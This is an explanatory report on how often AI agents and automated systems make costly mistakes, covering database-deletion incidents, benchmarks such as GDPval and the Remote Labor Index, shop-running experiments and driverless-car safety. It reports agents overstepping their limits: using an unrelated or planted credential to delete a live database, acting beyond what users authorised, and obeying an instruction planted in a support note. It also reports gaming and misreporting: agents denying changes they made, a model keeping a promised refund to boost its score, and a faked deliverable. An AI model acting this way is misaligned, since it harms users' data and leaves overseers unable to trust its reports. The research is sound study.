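
In this version of events, an engineer changed the site, not an agent. But if the engineer adopted the advice without checking it, the decision was still automated. The wiki might have misled a person too, though someone reading the page itself would have had a better chance of noticing that it was old. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. Those weak limits explain why the mistake did so much damage, but the engineer made it because of the advice.

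Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Fortune had repeated a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and CNBC reported that a senior vice president had promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site. Amazon's denial and the senior vice president's promise are compatible if the extra checks applied to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI.

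### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-hire firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live database on 24 April 2026. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, the coding tool whose support chatbot had invented a device limit a year earlier.

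The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, with a single command, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

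Two ordinary safeguards were missing. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to everything in Crane's Railway account. Crane claims that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also gave anyone who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

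Railway already knew about the second gap. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions by this route were immediate and permanent.

On the Saturday morning after the deletion, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway then recovered the data from copies it stores elsewhere in case of disaster, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab says the backups had only appeared to be gone, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still describes them as unrecoverable. Railway now applies a 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

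Abdelwahab confirms the command, the token and the token's excessive access. Railway could see the commands it received but not what happened on Crane's computer before that, so the only evidence for the staging task, the credential problem and the search for a token is what Crane and the agent said. Crane wrote his account after contacting lawyers and before the data was restored. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many readers thought PocketOS shared the blame.

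### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane called this a confession. Replit's agent likewise wrote that it had panicked and made "a catastrophic error of judgment".

Parts of these statements can be checked against records. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, so its statement is reasonable evidence that it had been given them. The statement is much weaker evidence of why the agent broke them. A language model writes an explanation like any other text, by predicting what fits the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no access to information about how it produced its earlier output.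 It can reread the list of commands and write a plausible explanation of them, as could anyone else with the log.

The wording of Lemkin's question also matters. It began "So you deleted our entire database without permission", according to Tom's Hardware. An accusation like that is likely to get an apology, and training on people's ratings tends to make models agree with the user. The word "panicked" probably comes from the way people apologise, and there is no evidence that it describes anything inside the model.

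Self-criticism is a poor sign of self-knowledge in experiments as well. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers tested how six models judged an author's age, then revealed the truth and asked for explanations. The most biased model also gave the most self-critical explanations, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, far more than any other model. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people also invent reasons for their choices, citing psychological research from 1977.

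Agents don't reliably report what they did, let alone why. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 9,468 trials in which agents managed databases for an invented shop. At least 20% of the trials in which agents did damage ended without a usable explanation of what had happened, usually because the agent had run out of turns. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

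A better way to find the cause is to rerun the scenario with one thing changed. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause the report blamed. In the Replit rebuild, the agent had to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests used the live database. Agents wiped the live data in about half of these sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

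This supports Lemkin's view that the shared database was to blame, although the rebuild is not an exact copy. The agents in the rebuild lost the data by running tests, whereas Lemkin's reportedly ran destructive commands after seeing empty results.

Wang and colleagues also added notes to the information agents received from their tools. Repeating a rule didn't prevent most of the harm, which fits Lemkin's experience of writing instructions in capital letters. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as tests that would erase live data, reduced harm for all five models and cut it to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An equally long note that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83–98%. The agents therefore seem to have failed mainly because they didn't take the danger into account. The PocketOS agent's statement also suggests this, but the experiment is much stronger evidence.

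### How often agents do damage in tests

Across 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, the five models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of runs without the blamed cause. Wang and colleagues designed the control runs so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm, which made a rate close to zero almost inevitable. The 18–33% figure is more informative, because agents could have completed those tasks safely.

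Kaya and colleagues tested models on everyday jobs with a hidden hazard, such as clearing disk space or resetting a staging copy. With the databases' standard settings, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and from zero to 15% depending on the database software. Apache Cassandra lost no protected data in 432 trials because it saves a snapshot before deleting a table.

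Some of these losses are arguably not errors. One task was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and a backup copy of the orders table wasn't on it. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, only that backup copy was lost. The loss rate for original data alone was 11% on a database called Valkey and no more than 7% on any other. Many of the Valkey losses came from commands that were meant for staging but emptied the live data. The PocketOS agent similarly said it had intended to delete a staging volume.

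These agents used small models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On three of the nine databases, they completed only 8–26% of ordinary tasks. Larger models may do better or worse.

Other tests count any action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it destroys anything. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the instructions didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none when they did. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the study, suggests that the agent was responding to that statement rather than working out the limits from the task.

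| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Repeating the harm from a reported incident | 18–33%, by model |
| Kaya and colleagues | Permanently losing protected data, standard settings | 3.0–16.8%, by model |
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | Any unauthorised action by Claude Code, with no statement of what is allowed | 17.1% |
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) | Changing an unrelated file during a file-management task | Up to 21.5% |

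These figures don't measure how often agents damage real systems, because the researchers put a hazard or a temptation in the tasks. If one job in 1,000 contained a hazard like those in the rebuilds, and the agent did harm in 25% of such jobs, it would do harm in one job in 4,000. A firm that gave agents 200 jobs a day would then have an incident about every 20 days. The 25% is close to what Wang and colleagues measured, but the one in 1,000 is a guess.

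Records of real work could replace the guess about how often coding agents destroy data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. In one, a developer who wanted to add a login feature said that the agent's changes had destroyed existing user data, and that its next changes would have deleted the user accounts again. To calculate a rate of destructive actions from such sessions, researchers would need to know how many gave the agent access to live data, and so the chance to delete it.

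Press reports are less reliable. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. According to one headline, an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Bad permissions or a new kind of risk

Amazon argues that the Kiro incident could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The same is true of the Replit and PocketOS incidents. An engineer could have run the wrong tests against Replit's shared database, or used Crane's token to delete the wrong volume. Separate databases, a narrower token or a second person's approval would have protected against mistakes by both people and agents.

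A person could make the same mistake, but that doesn't show how often people do. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But comparing the two would require error rates for similar changes made with and without an agent.

Agents also use excessive permissions in ways that older software can't. A script written to update web addresses will never use its token to delete a database, even if the token allows it, because nobody wrote that command into the script. Railway had designed its system for such scripts. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task that "can drift". A token that was fairly safe for a script to use therefore became dangerous once an agent could read the file containing it.

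Kaya and colleagues tested a similar situation by hiding an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with limited permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), but most never saw it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20, mostly to make a change that its own account couldn't. The PocketOS agent reportedly did the same when its own credential failed. A human engineer might also borrow a colleague's password, but is more likely to know that doing so could get them fired.

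Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. Permissions limit how much an agent can destroy, and its behaviour affects how often it comes near that limit. Tightening permissions is the more dependable remedy because it works even when the agent ignores or misunderstands its instructions.

Restricting access has limits too, because an agent that needs to delete rows to do its job can delete the wrong ones. When Kaya and colleagues followed the vendors' advice on restricting access, the loss of original data stopped on Valkey and Apache Kafka but hardly changed on four other systems, where the restricted accounts could still delete individual records. Up to about half of the remaining loss came from agents obeying an instruction the researchers had planted in a customer-support note.

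Backups that the agent can't reach can undo some of the damage that permissions can't prevent. They saved the data at PocketOS and at DataTalks.Club, where a coding agent deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. AWS restored the database a day later from a copy that its support staff held. In scripted tests of 22 standard mistakes on four databases, the vendors' minimum backup arrangements recovered all the protected data. But on two of the databases, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration.

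## Experiments that give AI business decisions and whole jobs

Most errors in office work are harder to notice than a deleted database. A spreadsheet may have a wrong total, or a report may leave out half of what the client asked for. Researchers have measured such failures by giving AI models complete pieces of work, or a small business to run, and comparing the results with what people did.

### GDPval: office work graded by experts

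For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked office professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work and supply the finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The researchers graded models on 220 of these tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. A task took a professional nearly seven hours on average.

Seven models attempted every task three times. Three experts from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt with the professional's version, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The files had no labels, but the experts could sometimes guess the source because Grok's files occasionally included its name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

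In later results, the top model matched or beat the professionals about 74% of the time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on GDPval's tasks with a rating of 1890. That rating compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer a person's work.

A loss in GDPval isn't necessarily an error either, because a usable report loses if the professional's is better. The researchers therefore asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and combining that figure with the ratings gives a rough estimate for all its work.

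| Experts' rating | Share of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share of all its deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 3% | 1.8% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable, but worse than the professional's | about 48% | 29% |
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% | 14% |

A deliverable counted as "catastrophic" if it would be harmful or dangerously wrong to use, for example because it insulted a customer, gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. About one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. The experts didn't rate the professionals' work this way, so there is no human rate to compare this with. A newer model loses less often, but we can't tell from its win rate whether its catastrophic mistakes have become rarer too.

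Such mistakes can cancel out the savings from using a model. A professional's work on a task cost $361 on average, and checking a model's attempt cost $86. If GPT-5 tried each task first and a professional redid the 61% on which it lost, the average cost would fall to about $307, a saving of $54. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If the checker overlooked one catastrophic deliverable in ten, the firm would use a catastrophic deliverable about once every 550 tasks. The saving would then disappear if each did more than about $30,000 of damage, assuming professionals never make such mistakes.

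GDPval's instructions are also more complete than most managers' requests. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse.

### The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 larger projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and product design. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633.

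Three graders compared the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The AI passed if most of them thought its work was at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly all the work fails.

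The difference between this 2.5% and the 47.6% in GDPval, published the same month, is mostly due to the kind of work tested. Language models are good at documents, which make up much of GDPval, and much worse at drawing the same house consistently from different angles. Mazeika and colleagues recorded poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. These failures waste time, but a client would notice most of them immediately, unlike a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet.

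Scores have since risen quickly. The July figure below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The numbers of projects are calculated from the percentages.

| Ranking | Best model | Share passed | Projects passed |
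|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is a doubling about every three months, which can't continue for long because the maximum is 100%. Some of the rise up to July came from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The original budget limit was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

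Small differences in the ranking mean little. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but Fable 5.2's would be about six percentage points either way if the 240 projects were a random sample. Fable 5's score also varies slightly between sources. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives it as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that the researchers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6% and still come first.

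### TheAgentCompany: a simulated office

Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index supplied every file the agent needed. In an ordinary office, employees have to find information and ask colleagues for help. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, tests agents on this in a simulated software firm with internal websites and a chat system, where language models play the other employees. Its 175 tasks cover software, project management, personnel, finance and administration, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025).

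*TheMCPCompany* (2025) explains that a program checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent completed 30% of tasks. In one failure, an agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat system gave another user that person's name.

Partial credit helps researchers compare weak agents, but it is less useful to employers. An agent that collects the right salary figures but sends them to the wrong person has completed most of the steps correctly and still left the firm worse off than if it had done nothing. The 30% figure predates all the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

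### Running a shop

Running a shop tests whether an agent can make many small decisions over a long period. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, the agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs, and the score was the value of its cash and stock at the end.

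Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its results varied widely. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and so couldn't fill the machine. A person would probably have waited a few days for the delivery, but the model looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure" and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it sent an e-mail objecting to "unauthorized fees".

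Andon Labs later released a harder version, again with a starting balance of $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,000 on average. In one run it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, which improved its score.

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

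Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, with newer models and better tools, the shop had almost stopped having loss-making weeks. The agent was still willing to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. One shop run by one company isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and its customers enjoyed trying to trick it. But the mistakes were real, and the tricks were no worse than those any shop faces from people who want free goods.

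Ordinary software may still be better than AI agents at the routine part of the job. *AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules.

### How much stock to order

Stock control is a good test of judgement because the best decision is sometimes known exactly. In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper orders goods before knowing how many customers will want, and can't return what doesn't sell. If each item sells for p and costs c, the shopkeeper should order the quantity q for which

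probability that demand is at most q = (p − c)/p

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three language models a version of the problem in which each item sold for 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. An item that costs 3 francs has a ratio of 9/12, so the best order is 225. An item that costs 9 francs has a ratio of 3/12, so the best order is 75. Each missed sale of the cheap item loses 9 francs of profit, while each unsold one wastes only 3, so it is better to order more. For the expensive item, these losses are reversed, so it is better to order less.

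People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150, so they buy too little of the cheap item and too much of the expensive one. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and South China University of Technology, tested whether models would do the same. They ran each condition ten times, with 15 rounds of orders and feedback, and compared the results with a human experiment published in 2000. The profits below are calculated from the average orders.

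| | Order, cheap item | Expected profit | Order, expensive item | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |

GPT-4 ordered 100 too many of the expensive item, while people ordered 59 too many. That difference is large enough to turn a small profit into a loss. For the cheap item, GPT-4 did slightly better than people. The models showed the human bias for both items, but consistently exaggerated it only for the expensive one.

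The AI models also reacted more than people did to the latest demand. When their last order had been far from demand, people still left the next one unchanged more than 60% of the time. In one condition, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand every time. Demand in each round was random, so high demand in one round was no reason to order more for the next.

Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which GPT-4 was the most sophisticated model and the least rational. Three models are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the smallest, LLaMA-8B, made the largest errors on the cheap item. The study offers better evidence that GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right order and then changed it for reasons such as "managing risk". In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the formula and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every possible order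 made money. GPT-4o's average order was within about one unit of the best order, GPT-4's was up to 13 units off, and LLaMA-8B's up to 123.

All three models are old. In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen reports that biases persist in newer models, some with different causes, but he gives no figures. He recommends giving models the formula and passing their answers through fixed rules before anyone acts on them. A firm that knows the formula could also calculate the order in a spreadsheet instead.

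### A hundred steps at 99%

An agent running a shop or designing a house has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent that seems almost perfect on any single step would therefore fail the whole task nearly two-thirds of the time. To have an 80% chance of finishing 100 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

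The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes, because only uncorrected errors affect the result. A programmer who mistypes a command sees an error message and types it again, and an agent can do the same.

| Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
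| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as cutting the error rate of each step to a tenth. Extra steps can make an agent more reliable if it uses them to check its work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. If each turn succeeded 99% of the time and no errors were repaired, GPT-6 Astra would complete 79% of tasks and Fable 5.1 would complete 55%. But Fable 5.1 could be the more reliable of the two if it used many of its turns to check its work.

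In its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it had a second agent open the files, compare them with the client's request and send them back for changes. The Center reports that this improved results but doesn't say by how much.

A second agent can miss errors too. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to make a picture of a bathroom from a 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. The picture looked good, but the 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to discover this, and agents are still weak at that kind of task.

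Some errors can't be repaired. The PocketOS agent could not undo its deletion, however quickly it noticed. The assumption that errors at each step are independent is also doubtful, because an agent that misreads the client's request at the first step may do the other 99 correctly and still produce the wrong thing. Checking can also do harm, as when GPT-4 replaced a correct order with a worse one.

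### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software, and records how often a model completes each one. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

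Few firms would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The real gap can be much larger. In November 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A constant error rate would have implied an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If it fails on some short tasks, its 80% horizon falls sharply, even if it can do other tasks that take a person all day.

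In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Estimates below that limit are also uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. These figures are therefore better for showing that models are improving than for deciding whether to trust a model with a six-hour job.

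Time horizons also don't transfer to every kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A manager therefore can't use how long a job takes a person to judge whether an agent can do it, except perhaps in software.

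### How far the scores apply to firms

Scores become outdated quickly. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5's record on the Remote Labor Index in about four months, and a firm that rejected agents in October 2025 because of the 2.5% score would have found a very different product a year later. Even a new score applies only to the tasks tested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. For instance, the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

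Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review, later tested six models on its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had just passed 41% of the freelance projects. The tasks came from one employer, so they are a small sample.

Tests can also make agents look worse than they would be at work. Graders judge the finished product once, whereas a manager can return a draft with comments, and a firm can require approval before an agent spends money. The GDPval calculation assumes that a professional redoes failed work from scratch, although correcting it would often be faster. Whether tests overstate or understate an agent's performance overall depends on the job, so a firm would learn more from a trial on its own work with its usual checks in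 place.

Like the published tests, such a trial would probably be too small to measure rare disasters. If an agent causes a disaster in one project in 1,000, a test of 240 projects has only a 21% chance of including one. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 projects without a disaster. Grading them would take about 1,700 hours, with three graders per project and the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per judgement. Running Fable 5 on them could cost up to $450,000.

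## Compared with people, and checked by people

A firm that measures how often an agent fails at the firm's work also needs to know how often its employees fail at the same work. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to be compared with human drivers. Many firms also rely on people to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments suggest that people often miss them.

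### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas were better at using a set of facts to predict outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Experts weigh the facts in their heads, while a formula gives each fact a fixed weight and adds them up, as Epic's first sepsis model did. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

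Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, they were about equal. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did worse against them when they had information from an interview.

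Where the experts did better, they usually had information that the formula lacked. In Meehl's classic example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Experts often defend their judgement on these grounds, and they are right that no formula includes every rare, decisive fact.

Experts too often think they have spotted a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overruling the formula. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80% right, and an expert reverses 100 of them. If he chooses those 100 no better than at random, he corrects 20 mistakes and creates 80, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To improve on the formula, more than half of the predictions he reverses must have been wrong, so he has to find cases where the formula is more than two and a half times as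 likely to be wrong as usual.

These studies don't support every rule that a computer can apply. They tested formulas against known outcomes, while Michigan's rule treated silence as fraud and could not establish intent. Many comparisons also report only overall accuracy, so a formula could score higher than people while missing more of the serious illnesses.

### Waymo's crash rate

Driving allows a much larger comparison, because American states record crashes and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo's figures imply that they had 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures also imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so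 for average drivers.

Luck is unlikely to explain the fleet's low crash rate, even with only three crashes to judge from. Its underlying rate could plausibly be as high as about nine crashes over the same distance, but that would still be 85% below the benchmark.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the places where its taxis operate. They left out freeways, and they gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. They also raised the human injury rate, because a federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75%.

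The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

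The result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, many of them trivial. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, but the researchers excluded 308 of them. About 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. The companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the excluded crashes. If that share applied to Waymo and all the crashes involving police should have counted, its rate would still be about 44% below the human one.

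The two comparisons give these rates of injury crashes per million miles, with the human rate second.

| | Waymo's comparison, to June 2026 | IIHS's comparison, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% lower) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% lower) |

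The totals agree partly by coincidence. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high as IIHS's. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of this, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives most weight to the crowded streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend more on Waymo's own modelling. The reduction is large with either benchmark.

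### Which drivers, and who was in the car

Both benchmarks are based on how people actually drive, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that it is equally legitimate to compare the software with how well a person could drive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want that comparison, but Waymo says the public data needed for it don't exist.

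The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety between Waymo and human drivers, although newer cars are safer whoever drives them. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90% lower than for recent models driven by people.

Empty taxis are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all the companies that operate automated cars. Somebody was injured in 28% of the fairly serious crashes involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the first figure rose to 44%, narrowing the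 gap by about 42%.

This doesn't account for Waymo's lower crash rate, since Jang compared the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that airbags inflate even in an empty car, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent. Its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so the crash record reflects software with some human help.

The results apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't voluntarily publish their driverless mileage in the same way, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

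### The car that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

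Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and it was designed to pull over to the kerb after side collisions.

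Two more errors contributed. The car was already in the lane beside the kerb, but an error in its estimated position made it try to pull over anyway. The woman was below the laser sensor's view, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports Exponent's view that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something.

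California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise says this was partly because state officials believed it had failed to tell them about the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the investigators' reports, adds that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its staff.

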